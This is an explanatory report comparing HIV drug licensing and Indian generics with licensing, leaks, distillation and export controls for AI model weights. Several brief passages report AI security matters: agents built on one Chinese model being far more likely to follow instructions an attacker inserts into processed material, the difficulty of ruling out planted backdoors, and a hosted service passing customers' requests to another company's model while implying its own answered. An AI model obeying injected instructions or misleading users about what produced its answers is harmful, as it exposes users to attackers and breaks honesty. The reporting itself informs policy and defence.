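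The early start seems to have worked. *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the FDA approved a generic from the Indian company Dr. Reddy's 16 months after it had approved Gilead's original. Generics of earlier HIV drugs often took about a decade. The licence doesn't fully explain the speed, because the health agency Unitaid and two partners had also given Dr. Reddy's money and technical advice.

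The first generic doses of lenacapavir for HIV prevention reached Zambia in November 2026. Uganda expected a delivery within days and Zimbabwe expected one in early 2027, according to the Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). Each person's injections should cost $40 a year, compared with a US list price of $28,218.

Few people have benefited so far. Just over 125,000 people in Africa had started on lenacapavir by early November, all using Gilead's own product. Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* says demand in Zambia has far exceeded what Gilead supplied. The Clinton Health Access Initiative, one of Unitaid's partners, estimates that 20 million people worldwide need preventive HIV drugs, according to ABC News' *Approval of cheap version of HIV-prevention shot raises hopes in low-income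 countries* (2026). Even at $40 per person a year, supplying all of them would cost $800 million a year, and donors have been cutting their HIV budgets.

Anyone starting lenacapavir injections also has to take four tablets over the first two days, so that the drug reaches a protective level quickly. Gilead's licences allow generic makers to produce the tablets but evidently don't ensure that any will, and the makers have little reason to, because each customer needs them only once. Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) reports that one licensed maker doesn't plan to produce them and another is still months from applying for approval. When the campaign raised this with Gilead, the company replied that supplying generics was now up to the makers it had licensed. Clinics could therefore have plenty of $40 injections in 2027 and be unable to start new patients on them.

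Gilead also limited how doctors can use the generics. Doctors can prescribe them to prevent HIV, but can use them to treat existing infections only in "heavily treatment-experienced" patients, broadly those who have run out of other options. UNAIDS (2024) welcomed the inclusion of treatment, which some companies leave out, but asked Gilead to remove the limit.

### The countries left out

Gilead's licences exclude 14 Latin American countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Argentina and Peru. They cover 24 others in Latin America and the Caribbean, but most of the region's people live in the excluded 14. Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru also hosted clinical trials of the drug. In its statement *Gilead, Governments Must Make HIV Prevention Medicine More Accessible* (allAfrica, 2026), MSF calls it unacceptable that Brazilians helped to test a medicine they struggle to get. It wants a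 price of no more than $40 a year in every low- and middle-income country.

*Gilead Urged to Expand Voluntary Licences for its Breakthrough HIV Treatment* (Cullinan, 2024) reported that campaigners asked Gilead to add Brazil, Colombia and Mexico as soon as it announced the licences. Brazil tried to negotiate instead, and on 30 July 2026 its health ministry offered up to $400 per treatment. The ministry said this was up to ten times the price in Indonesia, Thailand and South Africa, which have similar economies. *Farmacêutica recusa oferta do Brasil por injeção semestral contra HIV* (Bahia Notícias) reports that Gilead didn't accept.

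In October, Brazil's price regulator capped the injection's price at R$20,900, according to Bahia Notícias' *Injeção semestral contra HIV terá preço máximo de R$ 20,9 mil*. That is about $4,100, at least ten times the ministry's offer. In early November, the drug still wasn't available in Brazil outside a study, according to Prange de Oliveira's *HIV-Prophylaxe in Brasilien* (2026).

Gilead replies that it has found "the fastest and most sustainable path" to reach the communities HIV affects most. It says the 120 countries have high rates of HIV and few resources. It also says it is still looking for a long-term solution for Brazil, and it has signed a preliminary agreement with Fiocruz, a Brazilian public health institute, to explore making the drug there.

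In September 2026 Gilead agreed to sell lenacapavir to the 14 countries through PAHO's joint purchasing fund, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *PAHO Opens A New Pathway to Access Lenacapavir For HIV Prevention*. The announcement gave no price. Make Medicines Affordable's *A pathway is not access* (2026) criticises it for also omitting quantities and delivery dates, and warns that the fund could become a separate, more expensive market for countries without generics.

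Gilead's argument about speed is fair for the countries on the list, but adding Brazil wouldn't have slowed deliveries to Zambia. Gilead probably excluded Brazil for commercial reasons. A high price can be profitable in a country as unequal as Brazil, and a low one there would encourage Mexico and Colombia to ask for the same. Companies can reasonably say that somebody has to pay for research, but Brazil was offering to pay something towards it, since $400 is already ten times the generic price.

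### The terms of Meta's Llama licences

Meta has published Llama models since July 2023 under licences that anyone can accept by downloading the weights. These resemble Gilead's licences in form but exclude different people.

- **By region.** Meta withheld the rights to the image-reading models in Llama 3.2, released in 2024, from people and companies based in the European Union. It did the same with Llama 4 in 2025. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with them.
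- **By company size.** Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out has to ask Meta for a separate licence. Only a few firms are that large, and most of them compete with Meta.
- **By use.** Meta forbids military work, weapons, malware and attacks on infrastructure, among other things. It also forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine or law.

Developing countries benefit from these terms. Unlike Gilead, which left out middle-income countries that might pay more, Meta left out rich ones whose regulations it disliked. The Chinese company Tencent has likewise excluded the European Union, Britain and South Korea from licences for its Hunyuan models. However, Meta requires users to obey trade laws, so people in countries under American sanctions may have no legal way to use Llama.

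Limits on use mostly affect people who try to comply with licences. A charity such as Jacaranda Health, which adapted Llama to answer questions about pregnancy, has to consider whether its service counts as practising medicine, while a criminal writing malware will ignore the terms. Anyone who finds the terms inconvenient can also use DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen 3, which have standard open-source licences that don't restrict use.

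### The LLaMA leak

Meta set much stricter terms for its first model. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. Meta reported that the second smallest beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests, although GPT-3 was more than ten times as large. Researchers could apply for the weights through a form, and Meta decided case by case. It accepted people from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories, and the licence allowed only non-commercial research.

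On 3 March someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Everyone who downloads a file through BitTorrent also helps to pass it on, so there was no central copy to delete. Another person then proposed adding the link to Meta's page of LLaMA code, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth.

Meta asked websites to take down copies of the leaked weights and sent GitHub, a site for sharing code, a copyright notice about a program that downloaded them, but the copies kept spreading. Meta also said it would keep giving the models to approved researchers.

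Other people quickly made the models easier to use. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model that they had trained to follow instructions. They used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model and spent less than $600 in total.

Some researchers found a way to share their improvements without publishing Meta's weights. The team behind Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, released only the difference between each of its weights and Meta's:

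Vicuna's weights = LLaMA's weights + published differences

The differences were useless by themselves. An approved researcher could add them to LLaMA and get Vicuna, but so could anyone who had the leaked file. Meta's restriction therefore still limited honest research teams long after it had stopped keeping the model from anyone else.

In June two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticising the release and warning that criminals could use the model for fraud and malware. In July Meta released Llama 2 and allowed most companies to use it commercially. By then Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for the first model. Even if it had approved only 1,000 people, each with a 1-in-200 chance of leaking the weights, at least one leak would have been almost certain.

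The leak is good evidence that an application form and a promise not to share can't contain a model that many people want. It is weaker evidence about how much harm follows from losing control of a model, because LLaMA was well behind the best closed models of its time and nobody has traced a major attack to it. A similar leak of a model like Mythos Preview could have been much worse.

### Gated downloads since 2023

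Meta kept an application form for later Llama models, but the form does not control who can get the weights. The licence lets anyone who has the weights pass them on with a copy of the licence, and other people soon posted copies that required no application. Users in China have complained that Meta turned down their requests, but they could download the same weights elsewhere. The form gives Meta a list of names and some evidence that users agreed to its terms.

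Access restrictions meant to keep a model private have also failed. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. In July 2024 a copy of Llama 3.1 405B began circulating, but this mattered little because Meta planned to publish the model the next day.

These examples probably make gates look worse than they are, since only the failures get reported. Companies including Mistral install weights on business customers' own machines, and few leaks from such arrangements have become public. A company with a valuable contract has more to lose from a leak than one of thousands of researchers who filled in a form. Mistral said that the leaked copy contained a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help to identify which customer a file came from. Like the colour of GSK's tablets, a watermark may deter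 a leak or help to find the culprit, but Mistral couldn't recover its model the way customs officers could seize the tablets.

### Enforcing a limit on use

No developer seems to have won a court case against someone for using open weights in a forbidden way. The best-known breach is the reported work on Llama by researchers linked to China's military. When news of it came out in November 2024, Meta said the use broke its rules, but it doesn't appear to have taken legal action. Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, despite its general ban on military work.

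After copies have spread, a court could still award damages against the person who leaked the weights, order a company to stop breaking the licence, and order websites in its own country to remove copies. It could probably also order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, a regulator, made the photo company Everalbum delete facial recognition models trained on customers' pictures without proper consent.

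These powers are useful against a large company with an office, a bank account and a reputation, but they do little about an anonymous user, or a military academy in Beijing that can ignore an order from California. Meta's legal position is also weaker against people who got the weights from a file-sharing site, because they never signed its contract, and copyright and trade secret law may not help either.

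The first difficulty is detecting a breach. Meta learned about the Chinese project because the researchers had described it in published papers, but someone using Llama to write fraudulent emails has no reason to publish what they are doing.

### Why drug licences are easier to enforce

Dr. Reddy's has a strong incentive to sell its generic lenacapavir in the United States, where the list price is about 700 times the generic's price, but doing so would be very difficult. Pharmacies and insurers would want a product with full approval, and the FDA has approved the generic only tentatively because Gilead's patent is still in force. Customs officers could stop shipments. Gilead could also sue and end the licence, and Dr. Reddy's would then lose its sales in 120 countries.

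| | Generic lenacapavir | Downloadable Llama weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make more | Six licensed companies with suitable factories | Anyone with the file |
| Who checks the supplier | Regulators, large buyers and Gilead | Nobody |
| How it crosses a border | In boxes that customs can open | Over the internet |
| Who sees how people use it | Clinics, which test for HIV before each injection | Only the user |
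| What happens when a licence ends | Supply runs out | The user is supposed to delete the file |

Gilead's limit on using the drug to treat existing infections is harder to enforce than its list of countries, because the same vial can prevent HIV or help to treat it. But most doses go to public health programmes, which keep records and want to stay on good terms with donors and suppliers. Meta has no similar group of buyers that could report misuse of Llama.

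Patents help too, because Gilead can sue even a firm that never signed a contract with it. If AI developers had an equivalent right over weights, they could sue anyone who used a leaked copy, but they would still have to find out who was using it.

An AI developer could get closer to Gilead's position by licensing a few companies to run its model and forbidding them to pass on the weights. A firm in Nairobi, for example, could serve customers across East Africa from one data centre. The developer could inspect the data centre, audit the firm's records and end the contract if it sold to customers the licence excluded. The firm's customers wouldn't have the weights, though, so they would depend on it much as they now depend on an American company.

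## Suppliers outside the controls: Indian generics and Chinese open models

The Indian company Dr. Reddy's makes the HIV drug lenacapavir under a contract with Gilead. Until 2005, Indian companies rarely needed such contracts because India didn't grant patents on drugs, and these companies became the main source of cheap HIV treatment. Chinese AI laboratories are in a comparable position today, because anyone can download their open models without the consent of an American company or the American government.

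### Patents on methods only

India kept its British colonial patent law after independence in 1947, and foreign companies continued to dominate its drug market. Around 1960, a US Senate committee under Estes Kefauver found that some medicines cost more in India than almost anywhere else. The Indian parliament replaced the law with the Patents Act of 1970, which took effect in 1972. Under the new law, an inventor could patent a method of making a drug but not the drug itself, and the patent lasted at most seven years instead of the usual fourteen.

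Chemists can usually make the same molecule by several routes. If a Swiss company had patented a six-step route, an Indian firm that found a different, seven-step route could legally sell the identical drug. A product patent would have stopped the Indian firm, because it covers the molecule however anyone makes it.

Foreign companies' share of the Indian drug market fell from about two-thirds in 1970 to about a quarter by 2004. The patent law was not the only cause. The government also ran drug factories that trained chemists, controlled prices, and limited foreign ownership. Other developing countries also refused drug patents but never built a comparable industry.

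### Cipla's offer

Cipla, a family-run company in Mumbai, began selling a copy of AZT, the first HIV drug, in the early 1990s. In February 2001 its chairman, Yusuf Hamied, offered MSF a combination of three HIV drugs for $350 per patient per year. The patent owners had charged about $10,400 for the same drugs the year before. They charged around $1,000 even in African countries that had negotiated discounts.

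The three drugs belonged to three different companies, so it was hard to combine them in one pill in countries that honoured the patents. Cipla didn't need the companies' permission, and later that year it began selling a tablet containing all three drugs. Patients took it twice a day, and clinics ordered one product instead of three.

Within weeks of Hamied's offer, Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb announced deeper discounts for Africa. In 2003 the Clinton Foundation negotiated a price below $140 with several generic makers. By 2023 the Global Fund was paying less than $45 for a better combination based on dolutegravir. Waning, Diedrichsen and Moon reported in 2010 that since 2006 Indian firms had supplied more than 80% of the HIV drugs that donors bought for developing countries.

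The offer lowered the price of treatment but didn't pay for it. Most of the money came later, from the Global Fund, which began work in 2002, and from an American programme announced in 2003. The lower price let donors treat more people with the same money. A million dollars a year treats about 96 people at $10,400 each, 2,900 at $350 and 22,000 at $45.

### Product patents from 2005

India's generics industry survived the 2005 TRIPS deadline. Indian firms could still copy drugs patented elsewhere before 1995, including all three in Cipla's tablet. A firm already selling a drug that later received a patent from the mailbox could continue if it paid a reasonable royalty. But for newer drugs such as dolutegravir, the patent owner could now decide which Indian firms made the drug and where they sold it.

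Parliament also tried to stop companies from prolonging their control of a drug by patenting small changes to it. Under section 3(d) of the amended act, a new form of a known substance doesn't count as an invention unless it is more effective than the old one. TRIPS requires patents for inventions but doesn't define "invention", which left India room for this rule.

The Swiss company Novartis tested the rule with its leukaemia drug Glivec. The active ingredient, imatinib, dated from 1993, too early for an Indian patent, so in 1998 Novartis applied to patent one crystal form of it. It argued that this form was more stable, easier to process and 30% better absorbed. On 1 April 2013 India's Supreme Court ruled against the company. The judges held that the "efficacy" of a medicine means its therapeutic effect, and that better absorption counts only if the applicant shows that it benefits patients.

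Generic imatinib cost under $200 a month in India, compared with about $2,600 for Glivec. Novartis said it gave Glivec free to about 95% of the Indian patients who took it, and warned that the ruling would discourage research into better versions of existing drugs. Still, those patients relied on a donation that Novartis could end, while buyers of the generic could choose between several makers.

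### How widely people use Chinese models

Chinese open models overtook American ones in total Hugging Face downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total.

In August Alibaba said Qwen had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months (Rai, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, 2026). That is about 500 million a month, over three times the rate Lambert and Brand measured in February, so Alibaba may be counting more websites or more models. The company also claims more than 300,000 altered versions of Qwen. Hugging Face counts about half as many, with roughly 200 new ones a day, according to Constellation Research.

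Downloads are a poor measure of use. A program that downloads the same file for every test is counted each time, while a ministry that serves a million people from one download is counted once. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which poorer countries can afford to run. The Chinese lead is less clear among large models. OpenAI's bigger gpt-oss model was far more popular than is normal for its size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 were less popular than is normal for theirs.

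Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Qwen, as Sunbird did in Uganda. American companies also use Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that the start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent. It also compares prices per million output tokens: $50 for Claude Fable 5, $15 for Kimi K3, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek V4 costs about a fifty-seventh as much as Claude Fable 5, a bigger gap than the one between Cipla's price and the patent owners' in 2001. But DeepSeek V4 is months behind the best American models, whereas Cipla's tablet contained the same drugs as the originals.

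### Why Chinese companies give weights away

Unlike Cipla, which earned money from every tablet it sold, a Chinese laboratory earns nothing when someone downloads its model, and other companies can run the model in competition with it. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, attribute the decision to release open models largely to China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. A company that can't serve the whole world from its own data centres gives up less by letting others run its models on theirs, and it can learn from what they do. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements that attract more users.

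Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their processors to a model directly. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that eight of them had a new DeepSeek model running on the day of its release this spring. Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, so software that suits Huawei's chips is valuable.

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024, then changed its mind after DeepSeek became famous for publishing R1. Li Zixuan, a product director at the company, said that Americans wouldn't accept a hosted service from a Chinese firm, so publishing weights was the only way into their market. Some Chinese scholars have larger ambitions for these models. Cheung and Wang quote a law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards and rules too.

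Chinese companies hope to earn money indirectly from their open models. Qwen brings customers to Alibaba's cloud business. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement. Sharma reports that Moonshot's revenue from hosted access has tripled since the release.

These motives may not last. A Chinese company with plenty of processors and the best model in the world would have much less reason to give it away. ByteDance already keeps its main models closed, and Alibaba withheld its largest ones from late 2025 until this summer. China has several laboratories that publish weights, so if one stopped, others could continue, just as Indian firms could keep making a drug after a competitor dropped it. But the Chinese government could tell all of its laboratories to stop.

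### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founders. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Cuba and Serbia. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. Most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

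Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade ago. The bank offers loans, but WAICO mainly offers access to models that members could already download, so its value will depend on whether it also provides training and computing power. WAICO had not settled its leadership when SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* described its launch.

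The timing helped China because the American order that cut off Claude Fable 5 was only a month old. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites a Politico report that American executives feared the order would undermine their government's efforts to sell AI abroad.

In September President Xi Jinping went further at a summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. He proposed an open-source AI zone for the group and a programme to industrialise with AI. The summit's declaration did not adopt the zone, according to AIthropology Lab's Hindi-language essay *खुला होना साझा होना नहीं है* (2026). Members agreed only to make AI resources more widely available. India, which hosted the summit, isn't among WAICO's founders. China will chair BRICS in 2027 and can propose the zone again.

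### Distillation as copying

Western drug executives called Cipla and its competitors pirates, and American AI companies now make similar accusations against Chinese laboratories over distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) calls the technique legitimate in itself, but accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

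The numbers have since grown. In June Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba had been responsible for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million. The periods differ from company to company, so daily averages are easier to compare.

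| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including the first four in the table, of distilling American models. OpenAI accused Moonshot on 30 September, as Ruberry reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

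China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry had made a similar statement in July. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its annotated translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

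American companies learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, has disclosed that it used Kimi K2.5 to produce some of the training data for its own open model. But Moonshot, Kimi's developer, had published the model for others to build on, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude this way.

In July, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing American technology to build K3, and other officials mentioned Claude Fable 5 in their claims. A Moonshot employee replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in two weeks. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, also quotes researchers who point out that nobody holds copyright in a model's answers. The argument about dates is a good one for Fable, although Fable had also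 been available before the June shutdown. It doesn't apply to Anthropic's older Opus models, which are the ones Anthropic says Moonshot copied.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the Global Times, reports that a Chinese expert, Tian Feng, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". The charge has some historical basis, since several European countries built drug industries before they granted drug patents. But Cipla broke no Indian law and could read the descriptions that patent owners had to publish. Whatever one thinks of copying, the Chinese companies got their material by fraud if Anthropic is right about the false accounts.

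EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that none of these counts measures how much the Chinese models improved as a result. Anthropic's new safeguards may soon provide better evidence. In October the company said they left distillers with 90% to 99% less data. If distillation accounted for much of the Chinese models' progress, they should fall further behind during 2027. Defenders would then have more time to prepare, but clinics that rely on Kimi would lose out, much as patients did when India stopped copying new drugs.

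### Dependence, censorship and security

Sharma compares Chinese models with the telephone networks that the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE built in poorer countries with Chinese state loans. ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion for a national network in 2006, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia came to rely on ZTE so heavily that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power. Nobody has publicly confirmed that China spied through hidden access to Huawei's equipment. In Sharma's view, China's power came from being the supplier that countries had to return to.

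Model weights are much easier to replace than a telephone network. Sharma accepts that a ministry able to retrain an American model next quarter isn't really dependent, and Southeast Asian developers deliberately use both Chinese and American models. The greater risk comes from the equipment and services around the model. In 2025 Malaysia launched a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Malaysia could have kept a downloaded copy of DeepSeek despite American objections, but it still needed a chip supplier.

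A supplier outside American control can still be restricted by its own government. In spring 2021, during a severe wave of COVID-19, India stopped most of its vaccine exports, and African countries that had counted on Indian doses waited for months. China could likewise restrict new models.

Much of the official action against Chinese AI has concerned hosted apps. Germany's data protection authority found in 2025 that DeepSeek's app unlawfully sent users' data to China. Ferrari (2026) points out in *The best AI you can own is Chinese* that a model running on the user's own hardware doesn't do this. Customers of hosted services may not know which company receives their data. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days while letting them think Moonshot's own model, Kimi, was answering.

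A downloaded model keeps the behavior it learned in training. In 2025 CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers and found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models. AI agents based on DeepSeek were also 12 times as likely as those based on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into the material they were processing.

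Anyone with the weights can try to correct such faults. In February 2025 Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Newer models may also be better to begin with. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than the other Chinese open models it had tested. A deliberately planted flaw would be much harder to find, and testers have no reliable way to rule one out.

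How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A slanted answer about Taiwan does little harm in a service that translates farming advice into Acholi, but it would be a serious fault in a history tutor for schools. A model that outsiders can hijack is a poor choice for reading a ministry's email, wherever the model was made.

### When one supplier holds back

Cipla limited the harm that Merck or GSK could do by overcharging. When an American company withholds a dangerous model, however, competition from Chinese laboratories limits the good this does, because the delay lasts only until the fastest rival publishes an equal model. Anthropic has warned that GLM-5.3 rivals Mythos at hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said open models with such skills would probably make the threat considerably worse. Both companies compete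 with Z.ai, but Axios reported that Z.ai also acknowledged it could not control how people used or changed the model after release.

An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest Chinese models changes little, because most people lack the computers to threaten China's security with them and the United States already has better models. That may be true of threats to the Chinese state, but a criminal gang that wants to extort money from a hospital can rent the single server that GLM-5.3 needs.

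An American ban on publishing model weights would therefore do little for safety while Chinese companies kept publishing theirs. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that such a ban would mostly push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

Restraint in China would achieve more, and some Chinese scholars want it. At a meeting convened in May by China's supreme court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control. Developers would register ordinary open models with the government, frontier models would need a security review and face export controls, and the most sensitive technology would generally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid releasing weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. By mid-August none of these ideas had become law, according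 to Cheung and Wang.

If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their best models, defenders would probably have more time to prepare because the strongest American and European open models are weaker. But developing countries would lose their main source of frontier weights. Patients in poorer countries faced a similar loss when India began granting drug patents, though that change had no safety benefit.

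### Quality checks and harm to strangers

A clinic in Zambia could trust an Indian tablet because inspectors had checked the factory. The WHO began approving HIV drugs for United Nations buyers in 2001, and large donors generally required approval from the WHO or a strict national regulator. In 2004 the WHO removed several Indian HIV drugs from its list after finding faults in the studies meant to show that they matched the originals. Checks on other medicines were often weaker. In 2022 investigators linked an Indian company's cough syrups to the deaths of about 70 children in the Gambia.

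No similar body approves model weights before a health ministry downloads them. CAISI and AISI test some models, but they concentrate on capabilities that worry their own governments, and neither has tested whether Kimi gives safe advice about pregnancy in Swahili. An international programme could check models for accuracy in local languages, political slant and resistance to hijacking, and donors could then pay only for services that used approved models. Ferrari also wants distributors to disclose which models a product descends from, because a model on a laptop may be a compressed version of one that was itself copied from another.

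Such checks would protect the people who use a model, but not those whom someone else attacks with it. WHO inspectors never had to consider whether patients might use HIV tablets to harm others, and wider treatment protected others because people on effective treatment don't pass the virus on through sex.

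## Export controls on model weights

Governments control exports of goods that can harm people far from the buyer, such as missile parts. In January 2025 the US government extended these controls to model weights for the first time, and in October 2026 the Chinese government proposed similar controls. Neither measure covered weights that people could already download. The American rule also exempted new open releases, whereas the Chinese draft would require licences for some of them.

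### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs most American export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. The rule sorted countries into three groups, which determined who could get advanced AI chips and the weights of the most capable closed models.

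| Group | Examples | Advanced chips | Closed weights above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Britain, Germany, Japan | Almost no limits | No licence needed for companies based there |
| Most other countries | India, Brazil, Kenya, Poland | National quota of about 50,000 up to 2027, with exceptions | Licence needed and normally refused |
| Mostly countries under American arms embargoes | China, Russia, Haiti, Somalia | Licence needed and normally refused | Licence needed and normally refused |

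No developing country was in the top group. The middle group included India, Brazil and Kenya along with rich countries such as Switzerland and Singapore. Because the bottom group followed the list of arms embargoes, Haiti and Somalia faced the same limits as China and Russia.

The chip quota would have affected India more than the poorest countries in the middle group. A single buyer could import about 1,700 advanced processors a year outside the quota, enough to run roughly a hundred copies of Kimi K3. The Indian government's AI programme alone announced more than 18,000 processors that month.

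For weights, BIS created a new control category called 4E091. It covered closed models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, meaning single calculations such as one multiplication. A common estimate for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × tokens of training text

For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

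An American company could have kept a controlled model in its own data centre in Nairobi if it met security conditions, and Kenyans could have used the model through an API. But the company couldn't have given the weights to a Kenyan firm or ministry without an export licence. Companies like Anthropic don't share their weights, so this part of the rule would have changed little at first. It would have mattered if a developer had wanted to license an East African company to run its model for the region.

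*BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that the rule exempted weights that anyone could download. BIS reasoned that the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since there was little point in guarding a model when foreigners could download a better one. A single open release from China could therefore have freed weaker American closed models from the rule.

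Nvidia called the rule misguided. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission objected because the top group included only 10 of the EU's 27 members. Tech Policy Press published a similar argument against sweeping controls in general: neutral countries that find American policy unpredictable may start to develop AI in other ways.

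On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, and told officials not to enforce it. One of its reasons was that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. The rule had taken effect on 13 January, but companies didn't have to comply with its main requirements until 15 May. As a result, nobody knows how well the country groups would have worked, or how many chips and weights would have leaked between them.

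### The dispute over Chinese models in 2026

The Trump administration at first encouraged American companies to publish more open weights, including in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The release of Kimi K3 a year later made the origin of open models a bigger issue. According to another article in Tech Policy Press, some officials hinted that they would soon impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation.

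Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works for OpenAI, was one of the best-known critics of open weights that month. The International Center for Law & Economics reports that he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage companies from investing in frontier research. He also predicted that they would lead to "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as "digital public infrastructure". The center replied that both claims rest on a misunderstanding of how markets create value.

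Ball's first point resembles the drug companies' argument against compulsory licences, and it has some merit. A customer who can get K3's answers for less than a third of the price of Claude's may stop paying for the research behind Claude. His second point may worry Americans more than it worries developing countries. India, for example, proudly calls its payment system, UPI, digital public infrastructure.

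The industry responded with an open letter dated 24 July. Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 250 companies and organisations as signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The letter, which doesn't mention China, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. It asks the government to provide computing power for researchers and start-ups, to avoid "premature restrictions", and not to treat ordinary distillation as theft.

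Many signatories make money when people run open models. Nvidia sells the processors, and Together AI and Fireworks AI host the models. Their argument about defence is still good. Hugging Face, which also signed, had needed a Chinese open model that same month to investigate a break-in at the company.

The Tech Policy Press article agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but says the industry's campaign went too far. It argues that developers of open models, like developers of closed ones, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

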